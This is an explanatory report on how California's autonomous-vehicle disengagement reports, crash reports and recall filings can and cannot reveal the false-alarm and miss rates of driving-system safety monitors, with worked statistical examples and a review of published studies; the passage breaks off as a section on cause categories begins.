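# Disengagement reports and fallback logs as field data on monitor performance

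## Monitors, takeovers and fallbacks: what gets recorded

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole dynamic driving task (DDT) in place of a human driver. This task consists of steering, braking, watching the road and responding to it. The system is designed to drive only within its operational design domain (ODD), which may limit it to certain streets, speeds, weather or hours of the day. Because sensors break, software has bugs and weather changes, developers build in monitors. A monitor is hardware or software that checks during driving whether the system and its surroundings are still within the conditions the engineers designed for. When a check fails, the monitor raises an alarm, which may lead to a handover to a person, a stop or a request for remote help.

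Monitors fail in two ways. They raise false alarms when continuing would have been safe, and they miss hazards by raising an alarm too late or not at all. Developers can measure both failures in simulation, but only for the hazards they thought to simulate. Testing on public roads exposes monitors to other hazards, and since 2014 California has required companies that test automated vehicles there to report each time the automation switched off. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that it meant the reports to give insight into each company's operations. Measuring monitors was not the stated aim, so anyone who uses the reports for that purpose has to know how an event on the road gets recorded in them.

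### What a monitor checks

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl on safety arguments, call monitors "guards" and distinguish three types. Environmental guards check for surroundings unlike those in the system's training data. Health guards test the state of the machine-learned model, for instance by checking whether small changes to its input flip its output. Behaviour guards compare the system's inputs and outputs with their permitted ranges.

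A sensor self-test is the simplest example. Developers usually know what values a working sensor can return, so software can flag any reading outside that range, both at start-up and at intervals during the drive. A laser scanner that returns a distance of minus four metres fails the test regardless of road conditions.

A localisation consistency check compares different estimates of where the vehicle is. If the satellite fix puts the car in one lane and the map match puts it in another, at least one of them is wrong. The developer Pony.ai ran such a check in its test cars. On 28 October 2021, in Fremont, California, the check treated a tiny rounding error in the software as a location mismatch and shut the ADS down. Less than two and a half seconds later, the car rolled into a street sign on the median. Pony.ai rewrote the code that evening. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report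 22E-016* (2022), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, the car's location had been correct.

The third example is a check for whether the vehicle is leaving its ODD. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a study of how vehicles get moving again after a safety stop, lists recognising ODD limits and technical malfunctions among the abilities that define an ADS. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) works through the case of heavy snowfall. If the detector recognises heavy snow too rarely, nothing triggers the required stop and the vehicle drives on in weather it was not designed to handle.

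Each of these checks needs a threshold, and no setting eliminates both false alarms and misses. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that an overzealous guard will interrupt the system too often, and they count both overzealous and insensitive guards among the causes of unsafe behaviour. The Fremont crash supports their point about overzealous guards, since the driving was sound until the monitor intervened.

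### Three events and the traces they leave

Fallback begins when the system cannot continue. Either a person takes over the driving, or the vehicle performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre and comes to rest in what the standards body SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) uses this term rather than "safe condition", partly because a stopped vehicle can still present more risk than society accepts.

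Suppose a test car with a safety driver is on a highway when snow begins to fall. The company designed the ADS for rain but not heavy snow. As the snow thickens, the ODD monitor's estimate crosses its threshold and the monitor raises an alarm. A chime sounds, the driver takes the wheel, and the car leaves autonomous mode. The car's computer stores the time, place and change of mode. Months later, the company lists the event in its annual report to the DMV, with the type of road, a plain-language account of the snow, and "autonomous technology" as the party that initiated the switch.

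With nobody at the wheel, the same alarm would lead to a minimal-risk manoeuvre, perhaps a stop on the shoulder, or possibly to a milder response. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitoring that triggers degraded driving, such as reduced functions, before normal driving becomes unsafe. If an alarm makes a car slow down for the snow and the car then completes its trip, there is no takeover or stop. California's disengagement rule gave the company no reason to report such an alarm, so any record of it would be in the company's own data.

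If the snow thickens and the monitor fails to detect it, the car may begin to drift towards the next lane until the safety driver steers back. The car's log again records a change of mode, this time initiated by the driver. The company reports the takeover to the DMV only if it decides that safety required it, and not if it considers the driver merely cautious. Even a reported entry has no field for a missed alarm, so a reader has to infer one from the fact that the driver acted first.

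Operators do not always have much time to take control. In August 2026 the developer Avride, which runs its cars on public roads with an operator on board, recalled software that could move a car sideways without leaving enough room for a vehicle in the adjacent lane. Avride wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that the manoeuvre could come with "limited warning", which significantly cut the time the operator had to take control before a collision.

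In the last version nobody reacts: the monitor raises no alarm and the driver is looking elsewhere. Under the former testing rules, the company had ten days to report any resulting collision to the DMV if it caused property damage, injury or death. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) explains that a federal order of June 2021 also requires named companies to report certain crashes of vehicles at SAE Levels 3 to 5, where the system performs the entire driving task. But if the driver behind brakes in time and the test car drifts back into its lane, there is no change of mode to log and no crash to report, so the public files show only uneventful automated driving even though the monitor missed a hazard.

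### The four outcomes

Any moment of automated driving falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the monitor raised an alarm and whether one was needed.

| | Continuing would have been unsafe | Continuing would have been safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm in time** | Correct alarm: the monitor flags heavy snow and the driver takes over | False alarm: a rounding error passes for a location mismatch |
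| **No alarm, or too late** | Miss: the car drifts in snow that the monitor did not register | Correct silence: an ordinary mile |

Almost all driving belongs in the bottom right cell, and it appears in the records only as mileage. An event's column is harder to establish than its row, because a log can show that an alarm sounded, but somebody has to work out what would have happened without it. In the Pony.ai case, engineers traced the fault to particular lines of code, and the location was either right or wrong. When a driver takes over in thickening snow, there is no such definite answer. The rates of false alarms and misses, whose formulas are in the next section, depend on sorting these events correctly.

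### What California counted as a disengagement

A takeover is any occasion on which a person assumes control from the system, including the end of a shift or a stop for lunch. A disengagement was something narrower. Section 227.50 of California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) defined it as a deactivation of the autonomous mode in either of two situations:

- when "a failure of the autonomous technology is detected";
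- when "the safe operation of the vehicle requires" that the test driver disengage the system and "take immediate manual control".

For driverless vehicles, the text replaced the test driver's takeover with a deactivation needed to keep the vehicle, its occupants or the public safe.

A detected failure resembles an alarm, because a problem was detected and the automation stopped. A takeover required for safety resembles a possible miss, because a person acted where the monitor perhaps should have. Neither match is exact. The rule did not specify who or what had to detect the failure, so a driver noticing a frozen display could fit the wording as well as a self-test could. It also did not specify whether a "detected" failure had to be real, a question the Fremont shutdown raises. A driver who takes over may have acted just before an alarm would have sounded, or may have misjudged a situation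 the car would have handled.

The field for who initiated the disengagement is a better clue to the monitor's role. Companies could choose the autonomous technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger. They also had to report the type of road, whether a driver was present, the facts that caused the disengagement, and each vehicle's autonomous miles per month. The rule did not require them to name the monitor that raised an alarm or judge whether the danger was real. The DMV's own summaries blurred the categories further. Its February 2026 release describes a disengagement as a safety driver taking control because of a technology failure "or other concern", which merges the two situations and leaves out driverless cars.

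### Three permit stages, three sets of records

California issues permits for three stages of operation, and the stage determines both who can catch a monitor's miss and who hears about it.

In testing with a driver, a trained person sits in the driver's seat, supervises the system and can take over at any moment. This is the only stage at which a human routinely backs up the monitor, so it is the main source of takeovers that suggest the monitor missed a problem. In driverless testing, that seat may be empty. The former rules required a communication link to a remote operator and a vehicle that qualified for SAE Level 4 or 5, where the system must reach a minimal risk condition without relying on a person. If the monitor misses a problem at this stage, no safety driver is there to take over and create a log entry.

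Deployment is operation by members of the public, or for a fare or other commercial purpose. It includes Level 3 cars, in which the system may hand the driving back to the person in the driver's seat. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) calls this person a fallback-ready user, who must be receptive to a request to intervene. Unlike a test driver, this user can wait for that alarm instead of supervising the driving continuously, so a missed alarm is more serious.

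Holders of either testing permit had to file disengagement and collision reports with the DMV, but holders of deployment permits did not. The federal crash order still covered deployment permit holders, and the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that crash data reached the DMV anyway. The exemption mattered more as the industry grew. All permit holders together logged just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, including 4.19 million driverless miles. According to the Assembly's paper, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Although the periods differ, a large share of the state's automated driving must have fallen outside the disengagement reports.

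On 28 April 2026, the DMV adopted rules that ended disengagement reporting and replaced it with several narrower reports, some of which also apply during deployment. Companies must now drive at least 50,000 miles with light vehicles, or 500,000 with heavy ones, at each testing phase before they apply for deployment (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

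The table below lists the main records and who holds them. Companies keep the most detailed ones, and outsiders mostly see what rules require companies to share.

| Record | What triggers an entry | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and takeover logs | Alarms, changes of mode, requests for remote help, as each company chooses | The company |
| Pre-crash sensor data | A collision; covers at least the 30 seconds before it | The company, which must be able to retrieve it |
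| Annual disengagement reports (2014–2025) | A disengagement during testing, with or without a driver | The DMV, which publishes them |
| Replacement reports (from 2026) | System failures, immobilizations or hard braking, depending on the permit; also miles driven | The DMV |
| State collision reports | Under the former rules, a collision during testing with damage, injury or death | The DMV |
| Federal crash reports (from 2021) | Certain crashes of Level 3 to 5 vehicles, in testing or deployment | NHTSA |
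| Recall reports | A safety defect in the vehicle or its software | NHTSA, from the manufacturer's filing |

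## What takeover counts can and cannot reveal about alarms and misses

California's reports record who initiated each disengagement, which separates events that began with an alarm from those that began with the driver. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) call these passive and active disengagements in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, and warn that imperfect human supervision distorts the counts. For example, some drivers take over only because the ride is uncomfortable.

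An analyst needs six quantities to calculate a monitor's error rates. The annual reports contain three of them, and only for the takeovers that companies judged reportable.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the reports? |
|---|---|---|
| *M* | Miles driven in autonomous mode | Yes |
| *a* | Takeovers that an alarm initiated | Yes |
| *d* | Takeovers that the driver initiated | Yes |
| *p* | Share of the alarm-initiated takeovers that were needed | No |
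| *q* | Share of the driver-initiated takeovers that were needed | No |
| *u* | Hazards that neither the monitor nor the driver detected | No |

### The two error rates

Of the *a* takeovers that followed an alarm, *pa* were needed and the other (1 − *p*)*a* were false alarms. Dividing the false alarms by the distance gives:

False alarms per mile = (1 − *p*)*a* / *M*

The miss rate is the share of all hazards that the monitor missed. The monitor caught *pa* hazards. The driver caught another *qd* after the monitor had stayed silent, and *u* escaped both. The total number of hazards is therefore *pa* + *qd* + *u*, and the monitor missed all of them except *pa*:

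Miss rate = (*qd* + *u*) / (*pa* + *qd* + *u*)

Both formulas leave out alarms that only make a car slow down, and they count every needed driver takeover as a miss, even if an alarm was about to sound. In a car with nobody at the wheel, *d* is zero, so *u* includes every miss.

### Two fleets with 300 disengagements each

Consider two invented fleets that each drive 100,000 miles. Both report 300 disengagements, or three per thousand miles.

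| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm-initiated takeovers (*a*) | 200 | 100 |
| Share needed (*p*) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Driver-initiated takeovers (*d*) | 100 | 200 |
| Share needed (*q*) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Correct alarms (*pa*) | 60 | 60 |
| False alarms | 140 | 40 |
| False alarms per 1,000 miles | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Misses that the driver caught (*qd*) | 20 | 100 |
| Miss rate if *u* = 0 | 25% | 62.5% |
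| Miss rate if *u* = 10 | 33.3% | 64.7% |

Fleet A's monitor interrupts safe driving three and a half times as often as fleet B's, but it misses a much smaller share of hazards. Neither difference appears in the headline rate. Ten undetected hazards would raise fleet A's miss rate by eight percentage points and fleet B's by two, because fleet A had 20 known misses and fleet B had 100. Fleet A would need 80 undetected hazards for its miss rate to reach 62.5%, which is fleet B's rate with none.

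A reader of the initiator field would see more driver takeovers in fleet B and might correctly guess that its monitor misses more. That guess assumes that *p* and *q* are close to the values in the table. If only 5% of fleet A's alarms and 90% of its driver takeovers had been needed, its monitor would have caught 10 hazards and missed 90, a miss rate of 90%, but fleet A would have filed the same counts.

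Chance adds some error even when every event is correctly sorted. For independent events, the 95% range is roughly the count plus or minus twice its square root. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) reports 58 disengagements in 97,780 miles for the developer Zoox between December 2017 and November 2019. That is 0.59 per thousand miles, with a range of about 0.44 to 0.75. Fleet A's 20 known misses have a range of about 11 to 29, and that uncertainty alone means the miss rate could be anywhere from 15% to 33%.

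### Verification bias

A company can estimate *p* by reviewing its alarms and *q* by reviewing its driver takeovers. Neither review covers the miles with no alarm or takeover, so neither would reveal any hazards that went undetected there. Medical researchers call this kind of error "verification bias." Doctors mostly order the definitive test for patients whose first test was positive, so they learn little about the illnesses that the first test missed.

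Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a worked example with 500 hypothetical patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. The scan looks normal in the other 400, and 40 of those have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among the patients with a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, which suggests a miss rate of 9%.

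But three in four patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with one in ten of those with normal scans. Scaling both groups up to their full size gives about 67 cases of disease with an abnormal scan and 50 with a normal one, which raises the miss rate to 43%. The share of healthy patients with an abnormal scan, the false-alarm rate, falls from 42% to 9%.

The same thing happens on the road when engineers check only alarms. They learn *p*, but their sample contains none of the monitor's misses. The miss rate is therefore not identified, meaning that very different miss rates would produce the same data. Reviewing the driver's takeovers as well gives a lower limit on the miss rate, because *u* can only raise it. For fleet A this limit is 25%. Even a careful review of takeovers cannot give an upper limit.

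Scaling up, as in the medical example, requires that nothing except the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. Driver takeovers violate the equivalent condition because drivers act on what they see, so the takeovers that occur without an alarm are not a random sample of driving without an alarm. Engineers would have to review recordings from a random sample of miles without an alarm.

Hazards are rare in such miles, and small numbers make the correction unstable. In the 500-patient example, finding one diseased patient instead of two among the 40 normal scans lowers the corrected miss rate from 23% to 13%. Cronin and Vickers also re-examined a published study of a human papillomavirus test. The study found no missed cases among the patients it verified, so it reported a corrected miss rate of zero. They calculated that a single missed case would have raised that rate to 30%.

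A review that finds no hazards is weak evidence for a similar reason. If hazards occur at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of meeting none in *n* randomly chosen miles is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) uses this factor of 3 to calculate how much testing a fatality target requires. For fleet A, a review of 1,000 silent miles that found no hazard would still be compatible with 300 undetected hazards in 100,000 miles. The miss rate could then be anything from 25% to 84%. To limit *u* to 10, engineers would have to review 30,000 silent miles and find no hazard.

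### Estimating unseen hazards from two detectors

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals they cannot all see. They catch and mark some, release them, and catch a second batch. If half of the second batch carries marks, the first round probably caught about half of the population. This method, called capture-recapture, has since spread to disease surveillance and other fields (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025, *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*).

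For hazards, let one detector find *n*₁, a second find *n*₂, and both find *m* of the same ones. If the detectors work independently, the first should catch the same share of the second's finds as of all hazards, so *m*/*n*₂ ≈ *n*₁/*N*. Rearranging gives the total:

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

Suppose a monitor flags 60 real hazards and a driver reacts to 40, including 30 that the monitor also flagged. The estimated total is 60 × 40 / 30 = 80 hazards. Together, the monitor and driver detected 70, which leaves an estimated 10 that both missed. The monitor's estimated miss rate is 25%, the same as the share of hazards the driver reacted to that the monitor missed.

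Ordinary takeover logs cannot supply *m*, because an alarm prompts the driver. In Fleet A, if the analyst credits the 60 correct alarms to the monitor alone and the 20 needed driver takeovers to the driver alone, the overlap is zero and the formula divides by zero. If the analyst instead credits the driver with all 80, since the driver did take over each time, the overlap is 60 and the formula returns 80, as if nobody had overlooked anything. Both results follow from how the analyst assigns credit, so neither contains information about *u*.

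#### Running the monitor silently

Engineers can remove the prompt by running the monitor in shadow mode. The monitor receives its usual inputs, and the software logs the time of every alarm it would have raised. No chime sounds and the car does not react, so the driver supervises without knowing what the monitor has flagged. Engineers then match the logged alarms to the driver's takeovers and check which of them involved real hazards.

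But this deprives the driver of a warning. Engineers can avoid that by testing a new monitor silently while the existing one stays active, but the driver's takeovers still depend on the existing monitor's alarms. Engineers can also record data from cars that people drive themselves, which *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2019) proposes for measuring sensor errors on a large scale.

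Keeping the monitor silent restores only part of its independence from the driver, because fog or glare can defeat a camera and a driver at the same time. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease counts, explains that the formula underestimates the total when being found by one source makes a case more likely to be found by the other. The underestimate can be large. In a hypothetical set of 200 hazards, half are easy to detect and half are hard, and the monitor and driver each catch 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Each finds 110, and on average 85 of these are found by both. The formula then gives a total of about 142 hazards, with about 7 missed by both, when the two actually missed 65. It puts the monitor's miss rate at 23%, when the true rate is 45%.

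Sorting hazards by difficulty before applying the formula would fix this example. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* likewise provides for separate estimates for each group where its two sources differed in the kinds of death they recorded. However, the estimate for the hard hazards would rest on an overlap of just 4. It would be 133 if the overlap were 3, and 80 if it were 5.

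A different error arises when the driver reacts before the monitor does. Steering away may remove the situation that would have triggered an alarm, so the log records a miss even though the monitor would have raised the alarm later. This shrinks the overlap and inflates the estimated total. False alarms that engineers mistake for hazards have the same effect, because the driver has no reason to react to them.

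A random sample, which Doerfler and colleagues call an "anchor stream", avoids the independence problem by design. In their example, the existing source is a set of reports of breast cancer recurrence in the Atlanta area, and the anchor stream is a random sample of 200 patients whose medical records staff reviewed. Because the patients were chosen at random, being in the sample did not depend on being in the reports.

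The simplest version of the design estimates the total by dividing the number of newly found cases by the sampled share, then adding the number of cases in the existing source. For fleet A, engineers might review a random tenth of all miles without seeing the alarm log, so each new hazard they found would count as ten. The estimated miss rate would be 25% if they found no new hazards, 33% if they found one and 40% if they found two. The sample is independent of the monitor and the driver, but the estimate is still as sensitive to small counts as those in the medical studies, and the method works only if reviewers can recognise a hazard in a recording.

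### Error rates from redundant sensors without ground truth

With three or more detectors, analysts can try to estimate every detector's error rates from the pattern of agreement alone. *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018) describes this method for the cameras, radars and laser scanners of automated cars. At each moment, analysts record which sensors report an object in a limited area around the car, without knowing whether one is there. A statistical procedure then searches for the error rates that make the recorded combinations most likely.

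Three detectors are needed because two provide too few numbers to estimate all the unknowns. Two yes-or-no detectors produce four combinations whose shares add up to one, so the data contain only three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns, the frequency of objects and each detector's miss rate and false-alarm rate. Three detectors provide seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough if their errors are independent. Allowing for correlated errors adds an eighth unknown, and seven numbers are too few to estimate all eight.

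In 2019, Berk and colleagues recovered the correct error rates from synthetic data, as long as their model of how the sensors' errors depend on one another was adequate. They say the main challenge is checking that model without a reference truth. Tests on real data have given mixed results. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) compared the method's estimates for five sensors with human-labelled data. The estimates had the right order of magnitude but did not match exactly. In *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (2023), Kryda, Qiu and colleagues closely estimated the sensors' reliabilities on a Waymo dataset, but their estimates were not robust to the choice of parameters.

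Correlated errors are a realistic worry. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of image-recognition networks on separate data, with different architectures and starting values, and the correlation between their errors was still close to 0.60. Giving the networks different views of the same object, to imitate different sensors, reduced the correlation further, but the errors were still far from independent. The image sets were small academic ones, so the figure does not transfer to cars, but it is a reason not to assume that a second camera-based monitor will fail at different moments from the first.

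Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, applied the three-detector method to something close to a monitor in ordinary production cars. Lane-keeping systems display whether they currently detect the lane markings, and a "not detected" status works much like an alarm. The researchers compared this status with the confidence of a separate windshield camera system and with hard steering by the driver, using over ten hours of driving in 13 vehicle models. The "not detected" status missed 53% of the seconds in which lane markings were hard to perceive, and it was correct 30% of the time it appeared.

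These systems assist drivers rather than replace them, and the recordings come from a collection of difficult drives. The estimated truth closely follows the windshield camera, so the result largely measures agreement with another camera. A poorly visible lane line is not necessarily a hazard. In 78% of the seconds when the status read "detected" but the camera's confidence was low, the driver was already in control, mostly in sharp turns. Yang and colleagues could not estimate from three signals how strongly the errors are correlated, so they tried several assumed correlations. The share of degraded seconds that the status reported fell to between 39% and 45%, which suggests that the main estimate overstates how well the display reports degradation.

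### What else moves a rate per mile

Even a correctly measured rate applies only to the route, software version and group of drivers it came from. In their 2018 paper, Berk and colleagues calculate a sensor's misses per hour by multiplying its chance of missing an object by how often an object is present. Moving the same car from an empty highway to a crowded street therefore raises its misses per hour, and usually per mile, even if it misses the same share of objects.

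The route also changes *p*. The lane display in Yang and colleagues' study wrongly read "not detected" in 16% of the seconds when the markings were perceivable. The markings were degraded in 13% of all seconds, and 30% of the "not detected" readings were right. If the markings were degraded in only 1% of seconds, as might happen on well-marked roads, about 3% of the same display's "not detected" readings would be right. A company that measures *p* on difficult streets therefore cannot apply the figure to easy ones.

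Driver behaviour can change the counts even when the monitor performs the same. If fleet A's drivers became more cautious and made 100 extra, unnecessary takeovers, the company would report 400 disengagements and the miss rate would stay at 25%. If they instead became less attentive and overlooked 10 of the 20 hazards they used to catch, the company would report 290. An analyst who assumed *u* was zero would calculate a miss rate of 14% and wrongly conclude that the monitor had improved. Zhao and colleagues expect this kind of drift as the technology matures, since drivers who trust a car more are slower to believe they need to take over.

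Software updates can also change the rate in misleading ways. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that disengagements may become rarer simply because a developer changed the threshold for automatic ones. Suppose fleet A's developer makes the monitor less sensitive, which removes 90 false alarms and 10 correct ones, and the drivers catch those 10 hazards instead. Reported disengagements fall from 300 to 210, but the monitor's miss rate rises from 25% to 37.5%.

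Hong and colleagues model the disengagement rate as a curve over time, adjusted for each vehicle's mileage, and treat the rate as a proxy for the driving system's reliability. Zhao and colleagues consider such curves useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a car is safe. An update can make a car worse, and a curve fitted to earlier versions will not show this until new failures occur on the road.

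## California's annual disengagement reports and the studies built on them

Since the first disengagement reports came out in early 2016, researchers have counted the entries, sorted them by cause and fitted curves to them. Several of the studies below include figures relevant to monitor performance, above all the share of disengagements that the automation itself initiated, though none of the studies was designed to measure a monitor.

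### Who filed, and on what form

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required testing permit holders to file a report by 1 January covering the year from 1 December to 30 November. A company's first report covered the period from its permit date to 30 November of the following year, which could be up to 23 months. The 2016 figures therefore omit Zoox and several other companies that began testing that year, as Harris points out in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. When Pegasus Technology Holdings failed to file for 2023, the DMV moved to suspend its permit, according to the trade publication The Robot Report.

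Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021) collected California's disengagement reports from 2014 to 2020 for *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*. They found that until 2017 the reports were scanned documents in each company's own layout. A standard template followed in 2018, and then spreadsheets that combined all the companies. To read the scans, Zhang and colleagues had to straighten crooked pages and use text-recognition software.

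Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021) note in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* that before 2018 not every company made clear who had initiated a disengagement. One Waymo entry from September 2017 in Zhang and colleagues' database attributes the disengagement to "a software discrepancy" but gives no initiator.

The later spreadsheets have nine columns, which Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, lists:

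- manufacturer, permit number and vehicle identification number;
- date;
- whether the vehicle can operate without a driver, and whether a driver was present;
- who initiated the disengagement;
- the type of road;
- a description of the facts that caused the disengagement.

A separate file gives each vehicle's monthly mileage. The disengagement file has no column for the time of day or the vehicle's speed, so an outsider cannot match an entry to a weather record or reconstruct how urgent the situation was.

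The initiator column comes closest of these to separating alarms from driver interventions. In a November 2020 entry that lists the automated system as the initiator, the shuttle developer EasyMile reported that its software had detected a collision hazard ahead and triggered an emergency stop. But the column records who ended automated driving, and a monitor may have acted earlier. Ward reprints an entry in which the driver took over by steering because the car "went into a fallback trajectory state" as soon as automated driving began. The software had apparently already detected a problem, but an analyst who relied on the initiator column alone would count this as a possible miss.

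Between 2015 and 2017, companies also reported the time between the car alerting the driver to a failure and the driver taking control. This time exists only if there was an alert, so it would have helped to identify alarms, but the nine columns of the later spreadsheets do not include it.

### How much driving the reports cover

Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles: Disengagements, Accidents and Reaction Times*, counted 460,097 autonomous miles in the first reports, which covered September 2014 to November 2015. Google drove 92% of them. Testing grew to more than 9 million miles in 2022–23 and fell by half to 4,498,066 miles the next year, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Twenty permit holders did no public road testing that year. The total was back above 9 million in 2024–25.

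The mix of test miles changed even more than the total. Cars without a safety driver drove 552,895 test miles in 2023–24, or 12% of the total, and 4.19 million the next year, or nearly half. Those miles can't include a driver takeover, so the number of driver takeovers per test mile would fall even if drivers and monitors performed exactly as before.

The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog published a tally for the largest fleets in the 2025 data in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. The piece is part of a campaign against a ballot measure that Uber backs.

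| Company | Test miles, 2024–25 | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,708 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The mileages add up to 4.72 million, which is close to the state's total for cars with a safety driver, so the tally probably leaves out driverless testing. Consumer Watchdog does not divide the disengagements by initiator, so many of Waymo's 174 could have begun with an alarm, or hardly any. Zoox had only 20 disengagements, too few to show much about its monitors even with a complete breakdown. If 10 of them had begun with an alarm, chance alone could have put that count anywhere from about 4 to 16.

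### Who initiated the disengagements

Only Google and Mercedes-Benz separated automatic from manual disengagements in the first reports. Dixit and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between the monthly rates per mile of the two types, and 0.82 between the cumulative rates. They attribute this to trust, arguing that a driver who has often seen the system disengage will be quicker to take over.

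If they are right, a company that fixed a monitor's false alarms might also see fewer driver takeovers, even if the car drove no better. But a simpler possible explanation for the correlation is the difference between companies. Google averaged about 1.1 disengagements per thousand miles and Mercedes-Benz about 980. The calculation seems to have pooled the two companies' months, and if so, a gap that large could produce a strong correlation without any change in how drivers behaved. The cumulative figure adds little evidence, because each month's value includes all the earlier months.

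Dixit and colleagues also found that drivers at both companies took control an average of 0.83 seconds after an alert. This average covers only cases in which the monitor raised an alarm, so it doesn't show how long drivers take to notice a hazard the monitor misses. Reaction times grew longer as the companies accumulated miles, and Dixit and colleagues again suggest trust as the reason, but mileage accounted for less than 3% of the variation at either company.

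#### Four later samples

Later studies had more data and had to decide what to discard. *Exploring the Who, What, When, Where, and Why of Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Boggs, Arvin and Khattak, 2020) started with 159,840 disengagements from September 2014 to November 2018 and kept 5,731. According to *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, about 147,000 of the discarded entries came from two companies that had described every driver takeover in the same words, so there was nothing to compare. Zhang and colleagues identify the companies as Apple and Uber.

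Boggs and colleagues also removed planned tests, events in parking facilities and entries without a clear cause or initiator. They dropped disengagements that occurred because the vehicle was outside its ODD, too, and this exclusion matters more for a study of monitors. Detecting that condition is one of a monitor's main functions, so the sample probably lacks many correct alarms.

Khan and colleagues report that drivers initiated 75% of the remaining disengagements. Song and colleagues say 25%, but they probably reversed the figure, since Zhang and colleagues also describe driver-initiated disengagements as more common in that study.

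Zhang and colleagues assembled 14,282 reports from 2014 to 2020. They too excluded Apple and Uber, and they removed every description shorter than five words to reduce noise. Some of the shortest descriptions look like messages straight from a monitor. Their examples of raw entries include "Motion planning timed out" from Apple and "Follower Output Invalid" from Tesla, both recorded as initiated by the automated system. A five-word minimum would remove both, and if drivers' takeovers tend to have longer descriptions, it would raise the share of disengagements attributed to drivers.

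The largest of the later samples has 39,273 entries from the reports for 2019 to 2022. Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025), in *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, found that drivers initiated 77% of them. Toyota's research institute, Apple and Mercedes-Benz filed 61% of the entries, while Waymo filed less than 3%, so the 77% figure mostly reflects the cars and reporting habits of the first three companies. Khan and colleagues analysed the 2022 and 2023 reports and found the highest driver share, 86%.

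| Study | Reports from | Entries in the initiator split | Driver-initiated | Attributed to perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boggs and colleagues | 2014–2018 | 5,731 | 75% | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2014–2020 | 9,511 | 82% | 14% |
| Kohanpour and colleagues | 2019–2022 | 39,273 | 77% | 10% |
| Khan and colleagues | 2022–2023 | All reports for both years | 86% | 17% |

The table does not show that monitors miss most hazards or that the problem is getting worse. Khan and colleagues note that some drivers took over as a precaution. The samples also overlap in time and differ in which companies they include.

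The studies also disagree on the trend. Boggs and colleagues found that disengagements became more likely to be initiated by the automation as the months passed. According to Ward's summary, *A Crash Injury Model Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (Sinha, Vu and colleagues, 2021) used reports up to 2019 and found that automatic disengagements became less frequent with experience, while the rate of manual ones stayed high. These findings are partly compatible because the first concerns the automatic share of disengagements and the second concerns their rate. If a fleet goes from 10 automatic and 30 manual disengagements per thousand miles to 5 and 10, automatic disengagements are half as frequent, but their share rises from 25% to 33%. However, if manual disengagements stay constant while automatic ones decline, the automatic share must fall, so differences in samples or methods must explain the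 rest of the disagreement.

The effect of road type is also ambiguous. Boggs and colleagues found that drivers were more likely to initiate disengagements on streets than on freeways. Ward takes this to suggest that the automation faces fewer unforeseen challenges in cities than on freeways. Drivers may instead watch more closely on busy streets and act before a monitor can raise an alarm. Both explanations fit the same initiator data, but they would lead a developer to opposite conclusions about the monitor.

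### From a line of company text to a cause

The DMV never supplied a list of causes. Companies wrote their own descriptions, and researchers turned them into categories afterwards.

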